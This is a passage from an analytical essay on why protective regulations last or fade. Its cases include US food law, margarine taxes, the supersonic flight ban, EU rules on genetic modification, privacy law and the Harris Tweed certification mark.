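The Act gave Wiley's Bureau of Chemistry the job of finding violations and preparing cases for the courts. Between 1906 and 1912 its staff grew from 110 to 146, and its annual funding from $155,000 to $963,780. The government moved enforcement into a separate agency in 1927, which became the Food and Drug Administration in 1930. In 1938 Congress replaced the Act with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is still in force with many amendments. The agency and the national system of control have therefore outlasted the original statute.

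For its first few decades, the system did a poor job of regulating the products that had caused the most anger. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act did not cover false claims to cure disease, according to FDA's *Part I*, a chapter of the agency's official history. Congress amended the Act the next year, but the amendment required the bureau to prove that a seller intended to defraud customers. This was so difficult that most patent medicines escaped control.

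The bureau did better with food, partly because it rewarded firms for complying by certifying the quality of their products and giving them technical advice. Law and Libecap judge that enforcement succeeded only where industry also stood to gain. This is an early example of policy feedback, in which a law, once in force, creates its own supporters.

### Did the law mainly serve large producers?

Some economists argue that food law protected favoured producers more than the public. Econlib's *Straight Whiskey and Dirty Politics* asks whether the whiskey rules were meant to protect drinkers from poison or distillers from competitors. The suspicion has some basis, since Wiley tried to enforce the Act in ways that favoured makers of straight whiskey and food manufacturers that did not use preservatives.

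The large meat packers gained even more. They fought the inspection bill until they realised that only government inspection would bring their customers back, and then supported it on condition that taxpayers paid. Congress funded the inspections with a permanent appropriation of $3 million. Senator McCumber told his colleagues that they had lost to the packers.

However, the producers who had hoped to use the Act against their rivals did not keep their advantage. Wiley resigned in 1912, and career officials without close ties to those producers succeeded him. Law and Libecap point out that the Act put few restrictions on new firms, even though firms usually capture a regulator to keep out competitors. Senators from states with large food manufacturers were not clearly more likely to support the bill in either vote. Some 300 food manufacturers approved a rival bill in 1906 that left out patent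 medicines and, according to McCumber, would have been very hard to enforce.

Large producers gained from food law, the packers at public expense, but the public also got better food and more reliable labels. Nobody has measured these gains well enough to say whose was larger. Gains on both sides help a law last, because the firms that profit from it defend it when the public loses interest. But such a law may do little where firms have nothing to gain, as happened with patent medicines.

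### The margarine taxes

A French chemist invented margarine in 1869, and it reached the United States in the early 1870s. Working-class families bought it because it was much cheaper than butter. Dairy farmers called it "the greasy counterfeit" and asked for protection. In 1886 Congress taxed it at two cents a pound and charged manufacturers $600 a year, wholesalers $480 and retailers $48. The Senate Finance Committee's *Repealing the Taxes on Oleomargarine* (1949) records that Senator Miller admitted when he opened the debate that revenue was not the main aim. He wanted the government to control the manufacture of margarine and to make sure customers knew what they were buying.

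Margarine output kept growing and reached 80 million pounds by 1900, according to the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*. The dairy industry concentrated on colour, because margarine without yellow dye looked like lard. By 1898, 32 of the 45 states had restricted the colouring of margarine, the Science History Institute reports, and a few, including Minnesota, required it to be pink. The Supreme Court struck down the pink laws that year.

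In 1902 Congress raised the tax on artificially coloured margarine to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on uncoloured margarine to a quarter of a cent. Manufacturers responded by selling white margarine with a capsule of yellow dye, which customers mixed in at home. In 1931 Congress extended the ten-cent tax to margarine that was yellow without any dye.

The dairy industry said yellow margarine deceived people, but buttermakers used dye too. Wiley, in *Influence of Preservatives*, called the colouring of butter "a fraudulent process" almost from the first, because it made winter butter look like June butter.

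Dairy farmers gained from the taxes, and most of the cost fell on households that could not afford butter. These households either paid the extra ten cents or did the mixing themselves, an objection Representative William Cowherd of Missouri raised in 1902. Cotton growers also lost sales, since margarine contained cottonseed oil. The South had opposed the original tax almost unanimously.

According to CBS News, butter rationing in the Second World War got millions more people used to margarine, and its makers lobbied for repeal. Congress abolished the federal taxes in March 1950. Sixteen states still banned yellow margarine then, according to Time's *Agriculture*, but most lifted their bans within five years. American Heritage's *Time Machine* reports that Wisconsin kept its ban until 1967 despite wholesale smuggling from neighbouring states.

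The federal margarine tax lasted 64 years, well past the 25-year test, and dairy producers were its main defenders throughout. This may be because small groups of beneficiaries lobby more effectively than the much larger groups that pay, a theory Kahn sets out in *The Politics of Unregulation*. Canada fits the claim about constituencies even less well, since its rules were stricter than the American ones and lasted longer. Dupré reported in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (1999) that Quebec still prohibited yellow margarine.

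The claim therefore has to be narrower. A single group of producers can keep a protection in place for decades, but only while those producers have more political power than the people who pay for it, and American dairy farmers lost that advantage after the war.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, the economist Bruce Yandle uses the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays to explain who supports regulation. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the laws shut down their competitors for a day. In Yandle's model, the moral party gives politicians a respectable public reason to act, while the profiting party provides money and other political help.

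Bootleggers and Baptists need not want quite the same thing. Bootleggers would oppose a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, so they care more about a rule's details than its principle. They can also leave the Baptists to monitor enforcement. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle makes the stronger claim that durable social regulation evolves when both groups demand it.

Both food laws had Baptists, who supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who stood to profit. In 1906 the Baptists were women's clubs and public health officials, and the most obvious bootleggers were the straight-whiskey distillers. In 1886 the Baptists were people worried about fraud and public health, and the bootleggers were dairy farmers. Only one of the laws lasted, so support from both groups cannot be enough to make a law last. That support explains how a law passes better than how long it survives.

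One difference is that the margarine taxes lost their moral justification. Honest labelling could deal with deception without a tax. By 1949 the Senate Finance Committee was satisfied that the general food law protected the public against adulterated margarine in interstate trade. The repeal bill extended that law to coloured margarine sold within a single state. It also required restaurants to label each serving or make it triangular, and transferred the money for enforcing the tax to the FDA.

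Congress thus kept the part of the margarine law that protected buyers from deception and dropped the part that raised the price to benefit dairy farmers. This is better evidence for the narrower claim than the contrast between the two laws, because the same Congress decided on both parts in the same year, and both covered the same product.

The food law also kept business support after Wiley left. Straight-whiskey distillers lost their favoured treatment, but national manufacturers still wanted uniform rules and the bureau's help. The margarine taxes had no other large group of supporters when the dairy farmers lost political strength.

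In his original article, Yandle lists changes that can break up such a coalition, including new technology, population shifts, unexpected cost changes and new information. Food technology changed enormously in the twentieth century, but this tended to strengthen the case for food law, because every new additive gave the public more to worry about and the FDA more to check.

### The Delaney Clause and Red No. 3

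In 1958 Congress added the Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, to the food law. It prohibits any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. Congress added a matching clause for colourings in 1960, as the law firm Covington (2025) notes. In January 2025 the FDA used the 1960 clause to withdraw its approval of Red No. 3, a dye common in sweets, cakes and some medicines. The government had first listed the dye as permitted in 1907, under the original Pure Food and Drugs Act. Food manufacturers have until 15 January 2027 to stop using it, and makers of medicines taken by mouth have another year.

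The FDA did not think that the dye was dangerous to people. According to its order in the Federal Register (2025), high doses cause thyroid tumours in male rats through a hormonal effect to which rodents are much more sensitive than humans. The highest human exposure, 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, is less than a hundredth of the dose that had no harmful effect on the rats' thyroid hormones. The FDA concluded that the dye met its general safety standard, but the clause required a ban anyway. In 1987 the agency had argued in court that it should be able to approve a colouring whose cancer risk was trivial. The judges rejected this, ruling that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid".

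The ban shows that a rule can still change what manufacturers do after 65 years. It is weaker evidence that the rule still does good because, by the FDA's own assessment, people will be little safer without this dye.

It also took a constituency to get the clause applied. In 1990 the FDA concluded that Red No. 3 caused cancer in male rats and ended the dye's use in cosmetics, but despite the clause it left the approval for food in place. Manufacturers were still putting the dye in food more than thirty years later, when the Center for Science in the Public Interest, 20 other organisations and three individuals petitioned the FDA in 2022 to withdraw that approval.

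## What the rule is written against: a machine, a method or an injury

The Delaney Clause could end the use of Red No. 3 because Congress wrote it against an effect, cancer, rather than particular chemicals. Other lawmakers have prohibited something a machine does, or a way of making things. The choice matters little at first, while the machine, the method and the harm occur together, but it can matter a great deal decades later if engineers learn to run the machine harmlessly or somebody finds a new way to cause the same harm.

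### The boom tests over Oklahoma City

An aircraft flying faster than sound (Mach 1) creates shock waves that merge on their way down. People on the ground hear them as a crack or a thunderclap, called a sonic boom. In the early 1960s the US government wanted a supersonic airliner and needed to know whether people under its path would put up with the booms. From February to July 1964 it had aircraft make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, on a schedule of eight a day. Borsky (1965) reported the results in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*. Interviewers questioned almost 3,000 adults three times each, describing the interview as a general survey about living in the area.

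Engineers measured each boom's overpressure, the sudden rise in air pressure at the ground, in pounds per square foot (psf).

| Period | Average boom under the flight path | Seriously annoyed | Could live with eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 psf | 37% | over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 psf | 44% | 81% |
| Final 7 weeks | 1.60 psf | 56% | 73% |

Borsky concluded that an overwhelming majority could learn to live with the booms. But about a quarter of residents felt they could not, even though almost a third of people in the city had personal or family ties to aviation and the test included no booms at night. Attitudes made a large difference. By the end, 92 per cent of those who thought the airliner essential and the booms unavoidable and harmless could accept them, compared with 57 per cent of those with the opposite views.

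It is also unclear why annoyance rose. Borsky mainly blamed the stronger booms, but the booms grew stronger as the exposure went on, so the test could not separate the two effects. An official commentary published with the report noted that the programme had added a fighter with a particularly sharp boom and that organised opposition had begun. When the planners weakened the booms for part of July, reactions did not noticeably change.

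More than 40 per cent of residents believed the booms had damaged their homes, and people filed 4,530 damage claims. Engineers found no significant damage in the test houses they had fitted with instruments. Fewer than 5 per cent of residents called the complaint office, but 70 per cent did not know where to complain, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how people felt. The commentary in Borsky's report also raised the question of how large a majority would have to accept the booms before the government could call them acceptable to the public.

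### Why the ban is a speed limit

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) never settled on a numerical limit. It proposed a ban on supersonic overland flight in 1970 and issued it in 1973. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the ban to the public backlash against the test flights of the 1960s and 1970s.

The rule took effect on 27 April 1973, according to ELR's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973). It prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States and its territorial waters without special authorisation. The aim was to protect people from booms, but the rule limited speed. Some commenters on the draft had asked the FAA to regulate the boom instead. The agency explained in the Federal Register that nobody had established an acceptable overpressure, and that a crew could not tell how strong its boom was on the ground.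 The machmeter, however, showed at once whether the aircraft had broken a speed limit.

Manufacturers also complained that nobody would finance an aircraft that might never get permission to fly. The FAA replied that the industry should bear this risk, because otherwise the public would bear the risk of being disturbed. None of the companies asking for a limit on "acceptable" booms had offered evidence of what was acceptable. But the agency also turned down people who wanted to stop all test flights, and it agreed that it should lift any restriction that proved unnecessary, so the 1973 decision allowed for its own replacement.

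The speed limit soon proved too narrow. *Supersonic Aircraft Operations in the United States* (Petronis, 2016) reports that monitors at Shark River, New Jersey, recorded a boom from an airliner 19 miles offshore, outside US territory. The flight had not broken the speed limit, but people on the coast could still hear the boom. In 1978 the FAA added a paragraph that, unlike the original rule, applied to the boom itself. It required supersonic aircraft using US airports to fly so that no boom from outside reached the country.

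Later the speed limit began to look too broad. At roughly Mach 1.1 to 1.3, with enough height and the right weather, the atmosphere can bend the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground, and people below may hear only a low rumble. Manufacturers had been interested in a supersonic business jet since 2004, and one believed this technique, called Mach cutoff, would comply with the rule. Petronis, an FAA lawyer, answered that it would not. Without an exemption or a new rule, a flight faster than Mach 1 was illegal even if nobody heard it. Petronis also doubted anybody could yet predict the weather well enough to make the technique reliable.

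The ban on supersonic flight prohibited even quiet flights, which is a better criticism of it than the claim that sonic booms are tolerable. Dourado (2023), who called the ban "one of the most destructive acts of industrial vandalism in history", heard simulated booms while visiting NASA scientists and thought even the loudest was not a big deal. But a few booms in a simulator are a poor guide to eight a day at home, and acceptance in Oklahoma City fell as the tests went on.

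### The proposal to limit the boom instead

In June 2025 an executive order directed the FAA to repeal the ban. On 30 June 2026 the agency announced a proposal to replace it with a ground-level overpressure limit of 0.11 psf, about a tenth of the average in the first weeks at Oklahoma City. An operator would have to keep every flight within this limit, show the FAA beforehand that it could, and obey any conditions the agency set.

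The FAA still lacked enough data to decide how much boom people should tolerate. It used NASA's flight tests of Mach cutoff and a 1980 study of Concorde's booms to find the level at which only the rumble and inaudible booms remained. NASA's experimental X-59, designed to soften the boom, would remain subject to the same limit.

The ban is still in force while the FAA considers the proposal. The comment period closed on 17 August, and the agency had issued no final rule by 27 August (de Vries, 2026, *The FAA’s Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric*). It plans to finish this rule and another on take-off and landing noise by mid-2027 (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Proposes New Rules For Civil Supersonic Flight*). Congress may act too. The House passed a bill on 24 March 2026 to allow supersonic flight if no boom reaches the ground, according to the office of its sponsor, Rep. Troy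 Nehls. A Senate committee has approved a companion bill, according to the business aviation association NBAA.

The FAA argues that its proposal preserves the purpose of the 1973 rule, which was not to prohibit speed for its own sake. The earlier documents support this. The operator would still have the burden of proof, and the proposed limit is far below what Oklahoma City residents experienced.

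Critics reply that overpressure is the wrong thing to measure. It is the peak pressure of the shock wave, and it leaves out how quickly the pressure rises, how long the boom lasts and what frequencies it contains, all of which affect how annoying the boom is. De Vries notes that experts convened by the International Civil Aviation Organization considered about 70 measures in 2014 and dropped overpressure early on. This objection is probably less serious at 0.11 psf than at a higher limit, since NASA compared the remaining rumble to background street noise. But the proposed limit is interim, and the FAA could choose a higher one when it weighs public acceptability against cost and technical feasibility to set the final limit.

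The new limit would also be harder to enforce. A pilot can read a speed from an instrument, but keeping a boom off the ground depends on forecasts of the atmosphere along the whole route. Once the FAA accepted an operator's method, the operator would not need approval for each flight. A resident who heard a bang could not easily show that it exceeded 0.11 psf.

The speed limit also had benefits that the FAA had not intended. In the 1970s people worried about airport noise and exhaust in the upper atmosphere, and the agency told them that those were matters for other rules. The ban reduced these harms anyway by keeping supersonic airliners off overland routes. Earthjustice and the Sierra Club now object that supersonic jets burn far more fuel per passenger than ordinary airliners. A limit on booms does not restrict fuel use. The proposal would therefore keep the protection against booms, provided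 the final limit is strict and the FAA enforces it, but would end the unintended protection against the other harms.

### European law on genetic modification

European Union law on genetically modified organisms regulates a method of production. Genetically modified soya from the United States reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government acknowledged a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness. Many Europeans doubted official assurances about food, and campaigners pressed supermarkets and governments to keep the new products out.

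After October 1998 the EU approved no new GMOs. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. No law established this moratorium, which continued because enough governments refused to vote for approvals. It ended in May 2004, when the European Commission authorised imports of a modified sweetcorn called Bt11. The labelling and tracing laws that governments had demanded in return for ending it are still in force.

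The European Union's main law on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) is Directive 2001/18, which was 25 years old in 2026. It defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been changed in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Companies need a risk assessment and official consent before releasing one. Two regulations of 2003 require labels on food made from GMOs, even an oil so refined that a laboratory can find no modified DNA in it. Labels are not required for accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent of an ingredient if producers could not avoid them, or for meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate modified feed.

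These rules still have a large effect on farming. The only modified crop that EU farmers grow commercially is MON 810, a type of maize grown mostly in Spain. But the EU imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed, so the law has kept the method out of European fields much more successfully than out of the European food chain.

A law that regulates a method must define the method's limits. Since the mid-twentieth century, plant breeders have used radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations, and the EU directive exempted this practice. Newer gene-editing tools such as CRISPR can make a chosen change at a chosen place, often without leaving any DNA from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only methods with a long safety record. A plant with a single planned mutation was therefore subject to rules that a plant with many random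 mutations could escape, even if the useful change was the same in both.

Many plant scientists thought this made no sense, because a plant's risks depend on its traits and not on how a breeder produced them. The court reasoned more cautiously that new techniques let people produce modified varieties much faster and in much larger numbers, and that the risks of these techniques might resemble those of older genetic modification. This is an argument about the method as a whole, so comparing two individual plants does not refute it.

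In July 2023 the Commission proposed separate rules for plants from new genomic techniques, and in December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text. Plants with limited changes that conventional breeding could also have produced would escape most GMO requirements. Their seeds would carry a label, but food made from them would not. Plants with more extensive changes would stay under the existing rules. The agreement also keeps plants edited to tolerate herbicides out of the lighter category, so a plant's treatment would depend on its traits as well as how it was made. The new rules would apply two years after the regulation enters into force, so the older rules still cover gene-edited plants in 2026.

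Whether this change preserves the law's purpose depends on what people wanted from the law. If they wanted safe food and a safe environment, lighter rules for low-risk plants could protect both with less effort. But some people object to genetic engineering itself and want to avoid its products even if they are safe. For them, removing the food label removes the protection. Supersonic flight is different because few people on the ground object to an aircraft's speed if they cannot hear it. A rule against a method suits people who care about the method, but it is hard to enforce when nobody can tell the finished products apart.

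### Privacy after the portable camera

George Eastman began selling the Kodak, a simple hand-held camera, in 1888. Two years later the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published "The Right to Privacy" in the *Harvard Law Review*. They complained that instantaneous photographs and intrusive newspapers were exposing people's private lives, but they did not ask for a law against cameras or newspapers.

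Warren and Brandeis argued that existing law already protected privacy under other names. Courts had stopped people from publishing private letters by treating the letters as property, and had stopped photographers from selling a customer's portrait by finding an implied promise not to do so. Once a stranger could take a picture secretly, without the person sitting for it, there was no promise to enforce. Property law was also inadequate, because somebody who wants to keep a letter private may care about peace of mind rather than the letter's commercial value. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the law should directly protect an "inviolate personality" against the press, photographers and the owner of "any other modern device for recording or reproducing scenes or sounds".

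In 1902, New York's highest court refused to recognise a right to privacy. A milling company had used a picture of a young woman, Abigail Roberson, on about 25,000 posters for its flour without her consent. She said the posters had humiliated her and made her ill. The court ruled against her by four votes to three. The majority found no precedent for such a right and feared that recognising one would bring a flood of lawsuits, but it added that the legislature could pass a law.

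Newspapers criticised the decision so strongly that one of the judges defended it in a law journal. In 1903 the legislature made it both a crime and grounds for a lawsuit to use a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The reaction was less organised than the campaigns against margarine or sonic booms, so the case only loosely fits the definition of a technology backlash. The statute is clearly a durable protective institution, because it still requires advertisers to get written consent.

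New York's courts have applied the state's privacy law to techniques that the legislators who passed it had never heard of. In 1984 a judge stopped an advertisement that used a lookalike of Jacqueline Kennedy Onassis, treating the lookalike's photograph as a "portrait or picture" of Onassis. In 2018 the state's highest court ruled that a computer-generated figure in a video game could count as a portrait, but the actress Lindsay Lohan lost that case because the figure was not recognisably her.

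However, the statute protected only the living, and reinterpreting the word "portrait" could not change that. In 2020 the legislature added protection for dead performers. The new section covers digital replicas, which are computer-generated performances realistic enough to be mistaken for the real person, and gives heirs control over certain uses in scripted films and musical performances for 40 years after the performer's death.

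The old wording has also left a serious gap. In 2015 a New York appeals court dismissed a case against an artist who had secretly photographed his neighbours through their apartment windows with a telephoto lens and exhibited the pictures. The judges found the intrusion disturbing but held that the photographs were art, which the statute's ban on advertising and trade uses did not cover. They asked the legislature to revisit the problem. Warren and Brandeis had worried about very similar intrusions, but the 1903 legislature had dealt only with the injury to Roberson.

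### The German census judgment

West Germany planned a national census for April 1983. Many people feared that computers would let the government combine their answers with its other records, and citizens' groups called for a boycott. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to start and gave its judgment on 15 December.

The court derived a right to "informational self-determination" from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. Under this right, people may in principle decide for themselves when others can disclose and use information about them. The court reasoned that people who do not know what the authorities have recorded may avoid unusual behaviour or stay away from political meetings, which would harm democracy as well as the individual. It also held that, with automatic processing, no data was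 trivial any longer, because a harmless fact can become revealing when combined with others.

Even with this right in place, the state may collect data where a clear law permits it for an important public interest, but it must specify the purpose and provide safeguards. The judges accepted most of the census questions but struck down provisions that would have let local authorities use the answers to correct their registers of residents. The government held a revised census in 1987, despite another boycott campaign.

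The German Constitutional Court's 1983 census judgment still restricts what the authorities can do. In February 2023 the court relied on the right to informational self-determination, which that judgment established, to strike down laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police automatically analyse large linked databases. No police force had such software in 1983, but the court did not need a new right to deal with it, because the loss of control over personal information was the same.

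### Does naming the injury last longest?

The argument for writing a rule against an injury is that people's interests change more slowly than technology. A speed limit meant to prevent sonic booms serves its purpose only as long as faster aircraft make them, and a rule about genetic modification needs revision whenever breeders invent a technique that it doesn't clearly include or exclude. But few people in any decade want strangers to use their face in an advertisement, whether the picture comes from a camera or a computer.

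It is more useful to compare what happened to the laws when a new technique appeared than to compare their ages. All three are still in force, so their ages (123 years for New York's statute, 53 for the supersonic ban and 25 for Directive 2001/18) show only when each began. Mach cutoff led to a proposal to repeal the speed limit, and gene editing led to an agreement to exempt some plants. When lookalikes, computer-generated figures and police databases appeared, courts applied existing privacy rules to them.

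This pattern supports the argument, but wording may not be the only cause. Aircraft manufacturers and seed companies had a strong commercial interest in weaker rules. Performers and their heirs wanted New York's law to cover more, and the German right also had the advantage of being part of the constitution.

The main drawback of writing a rule against an injury is that judges have to decide what counts as one. American courts outside New York developed broader privacy rights, beginning with Georgia's highest court in 1905, but generally allowed newspapers and magazines to publish true facts of public interest. In 1937 the *New Yorker* published a profile of William James Sidis, a former child prodigy who had spent years avoiding attention. A federal appeals court acknowledged in 1940 that the article was merciless about his private life, but ruled against him because the public had a legitimate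 interest in what had become of him. Warren and Brandeis had written largely to restrain the press, so this exception narrowed their idea considerably, even though no legislature had repealed anything. It also protected reporting that the public needs and that a strong right to privacy could prevent.

Broad wording also makes it harder to know in advance whether an act will break the rule. A pilot knows whether an aircraft has passed Mach 1, but a publisher or a police force may have to wait years for a court to decide whether it has invaded somebody's privacy. The victim also has to discover the injury. This was easy for Roberson, whose face was on the posters, but it is much harder for someone whose data an agency has quietly passed on.

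New York's legislature avoided some of this uncertainty by tying the injury to facts that a court can check fairly easily: whether an advertiser used the picture, and whether the person had agreed in writing. These limits made the 1903 law easier to apply, but they also left the neighbours in the 2015 case without a remedy. A law that covered them would have required judges to decide which photographs artists should be allowed to take.

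## Whether the protected thing can be told from its substitute

The supersonic speed limit is a *bright line*, a limit simple enough that anyone can tell whether someone has crossed it. New York's privacy law is less clear, because a court may have to decide what counts as a portrait. Clarity matters even more when a machine-made product looks just like what people want to protect. If people cannot tell handwoven cloth from power-loom cloth, buyers will usually take the cheaper one, and inspectors will struggle to enforce a rule that favours handweaving.

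A *certification mark* can make a hidden difference visible. It is a registered sign that only goods meeting a published standard may carry. The mark's owner vouches for a characteristic of the goods, such as their origin, material or method of manufacture. British law bars the owner from trading in goods of that kind, as the Trade Marks Registry's *Certification and collective marks* explains, and requires the owner to file rules for the mark's use that anyone can inspect.

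Protections may last longer when outsiders can check whether a product is the protected one or its substitute. Britain and India offer a fair first comparison because both have protected handloom weavers from power looms, Britain with a mark and India with a ban.

### Harris Tweed and the 1909 mark

People in the Outer Hebrides, a chain of islands off north-west Scotland, originally wove tweed for their own use. In the 1840s Lady Dunmore, whose family owned Harris, began selling it to wealthy friends. Mainland merchants later passed off machine-made cloth as Harris Tweed. In 1906 a London court convicted Henry Lyons of selling a "Harris Tweed" suit made entirely of cloth from Huddersfield, according to *The Courts*, an account by the island mill Harris Tweed Hebrides.

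The Harris Tweed Association formed in 1909 to own a mark and decide which cloth could carry it. *The Harris Tweed Story*, by Burness Paull, the law firm that advises the mark's owner, dates the application to register the mark to 15 December 1909. Outer Hebrides Heritage's *Harris Tweed* dates the registration to 1910 and the first stamping to 1911. The mark, known in the trade as the Orb, shows an orb with a Maltese cross on top.

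This was a mild technology backlash. The Association objected only to the name on the label of Huddersfield's machine-woven tweed, and did not try to stop the weaving.

### What the islanders gave up in 1934

At first the Orb covered only cloth that islanders had made by hand, from spinning to finishing. But mills had begun to open on the islands, first to dye wool and comb it for spinning (carding), and then to spin it as well. As more weavers used mill-spun yarn, less of their cloth qualified for the stamp. The Association could either keep the strict rules and stamp very little tweed, or loosen them to cover most of it.

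It loosened the rules in 1934. Walter Runciman, the minister responsible for trade, described the new rules to Parliament three years later (Hansard, 1937). Islanders still had to weave the cloth by hand in their own homes, but mills in the islands could now do the spinning, dyeing and finishing. Cloth from hand-spun yarn would carry the extra word "Handspun".

Malcolm MacMillan, the islands' MP, objected that a stamp for handmade tweed now went on cloth that was "mill-spun, factory-dyed, factory-finished". He also complained that advertisers were using the words about hand-weaving to suggest that nothing had changed. Runciman said the mark's owners had assured him about future advertisements, and he saw no need for more regulation. MacMillan had a point, since hand-spinning had also been island work and the new rules no longer protected hand-spinners.

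Burness Paull reports that the yardage of stamped cloth grew tenfold after the change, to a peak of 7.6 million yards in 1966. Other things affected demand over those three decades, but hand-spinners could hardly have supplied enough yarn for that much cloth. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that hand-spinning had "ceased to be commercially practicable" in *Crofter Hand Woven Harris Tweed Co Ltd v. Veitch* (1941).

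### The Orb against the Shield

The same case exposed a weakness in the mark, which controlled the Orb stamp but not the name "Harris Tweed". Some producers on Lewis bought cheaper yarn from the mainland, gave it to crofters (tenants of small farms) to weave, and sold the cloth as Harris Tweed without the stamp. In January 1938 dockers at Stornoway, the main port, refused to handle the yarn because their union wanted to protect its members in the island mills. The producers sued two union officials for conspiracy and lost, but the judgment did not settle who could use the name.

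Governments were also reluctant to settle what counted as Harris Tweed. A trade minister told MacMillan that tweed with the Orb mark was unmistakably Harris Tweed, but that "whether anything else is Harris Tweed or not is a matter for the courts" (Hansard, 1958). Two years later, another minister refused to legislate for cloth made wholly in the islands (Hansard, 1960).

By then a mainland firm, the Argyllshire Weavers, was making its own "Harris Tweed" under a shield emblem. The firm went to the Court of Session in Edinburgh to establish its right to do so, and the case ran from 1961 to 1964. Lord Hunter heard evidence for longer than any Scottish judge before him and ruled against the firm in a 315-page judgment. He held that Harris Tweed had to be pure virgin Scottish wool, dyed, spun and finished in the Outer Hebrides and handwoven by the islanders at their homes. The mainland producers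 dropped their appeal by the end of 1964, according to the Financial Times' *Harris Tweed Outer Hebrides Decreed Cloth's Lawful World*, and an English court reached a similar decision in 1965.

Lord Hunter's definition of the name closely followed the rules the Association had used for its stamp since 1934. If the Association had kept its rule that all the work be done by hand, it would have had to tell the court that most of the tweed from the islands was not Harris Tweed either. Dropping that rule, a concession MacMillan disliked, therefore probably made the case easier to win.

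### The definition in the 1993 Act

In the early 1990s some people in the Harris Tweed industry wanted to challenge the fashion designer Vivienne Westwood over her use of an orb emblem. A lawsuit looked unlikely to succeed, so the industry asked for legislation instead. In the preamble to the *Harris Tweed Act 1993*, Parliament accepted that a private company was no longer enough to safeguard the industry. The Act replaced that company, the Harris Tweed Association, with a public body, the Harris Tweed Authority, and wrote the definition of Harris Tweed into law.

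- *"Handwoven".* The Act does not define the word. In practice it means that the weaver powers the loom, and most weavers work it with their feet.
- *"By the islanders at their homes".* This excludes weaving sheds and factories, even on the islands. The Act does not define an islander, and in 1964 the weavers already included Englishmen who had married local women.
- *"In the Outer Hebrides".* The Act names Harris, Lewis, North Uist, Benbecula, South Uist and Barra, together with the smaller islands that belong to them.
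- *Finishing, dyeing and spinning.* All three must take place in the Outer Hebrides, but machines may do them.
- *"Pure virgin wool".* The wool must be new, but it may come from anywhere. Lord Hunter had required Scottish wool, and Scotland could not produce enough. The old wording has survived in people's memories, and the Harris Tweed Authority's *Spotlight on history* (2026) still describes the cloth as 100 per cent Scottish.

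A further paragraph lets the mark's regulations add requirements. They cannot remove any of those above, which only Parliament can change.

The UK Parliament also gave many people the power to enforce the definition. The Authority can ask a court to stop someone from selling fake Harris Tweed or holding it for sale. Anyone with a working or substantial financial interest in the industry can do the same, from a wool supplier to a shop that sells the jackets.

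By 1993 the islanders had given up hand-spinning, hand-dyeing, hand-finishing and Scottish wool. Most weavers were also moving from the single-width loom to one that makes cloth twice as wide. They still wove the cloth by hand, in their homes, on the islands.

### How inspectors check it, and what the mark cannot do

An outsider cannot easily recognise handwoven tweed by sight. When MPs asked in 1950 for an official distinction between kinds of tweed, the Scottish Secretary, Hector McNeil, doubted that drawing one would be easy. MacMillan answered that the Orb already distinguished handwoven Harris Tweed from any other (Hansard, 1950).

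The Authority therefore checks the process as well as the cloth. Its staff visit weavers at home to see how they work. When a mill finishes a piece, it signs a declaration that everyone involved followed the Act. An inspector independent of the mill examines the cloth and irons on the Orb. Buyers only have to look for the Orb and can leave the other checks to experts.

Inspection is easier because nearly all the cloth passes through one of three mills for finishing, where a handful of inspectors can see it. Makers who want the mark have to bring their cloth to the inspectors, because uninspected cloth isn't stamped.

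The Harris Tweed Authority's *Socio-Economic Impact Assessment of the Harris Tweed® Industry* (2026) counts 160 weavers in 2024, 150 of them under contract to the mills. They wove about 572,800 metres of double-width cloth, almost all of it on Lewis. In 1964 there were about 1,500 weavers. If one double-width metre counts as two single-width metres, output in 2024 was about a sixth of the 1966 peak, and each weaver made roughly twice as much cloth as in 1964.

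The Harris Tweed industry nearly collapsed in the 2000s, though imitations were not the cause. A Yorkshire businessman bought the main mill in 2006 and cut its range from several thousand patterns to four. By 2009 annual output had fallen below 200,000 metres according to the Authority's assessment, or to 450,000 according to the BBC's *Harris Tweed*. Local investors reopened another mill and brought back the patterns and the customers. The Orb protected the name throughout, but it could not create demand for the cloth. Nor does it guarantee weavers a good living. They net about £19,350 a year on average, though some work part-time, compared with a median income of £40,058 in the islands. Of the weavers, 73 per cent are over fifty.

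The Harris Tweed mark has kept power looms out of the cloth's production for more than a century. Handloom weaving had almost vanished from the rest of Britain by 1860.

### India's reserved cloths

India has far more handloom weavers than the Hebrides, and many of them make ordinary household cloth. From 1950 the government issued orders reserving some articles for handloom weavers, but it let small workshops with up to four power looms make several of these too.

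A government study team reported in 1974 that this had failed. *Parvej Aktar And Ors vs Union Of India And Ors* (Mohan, 1993), the Supreme Court's judgment on the later law, quotes the team's findings at length. Power-loom owners in Maharashtra were openly weaving coloured cotton saris, which the orders reserved for handlooms. They used lawsuits to delay punishment, and there were few prosecutions. Once cloth had left the loom, it was very hard to prove that it came from a workshop with more than four power looms. The team concluded that the protection had been "substantially only on paper" and estimated that each new power loom put six handlooms out of action.

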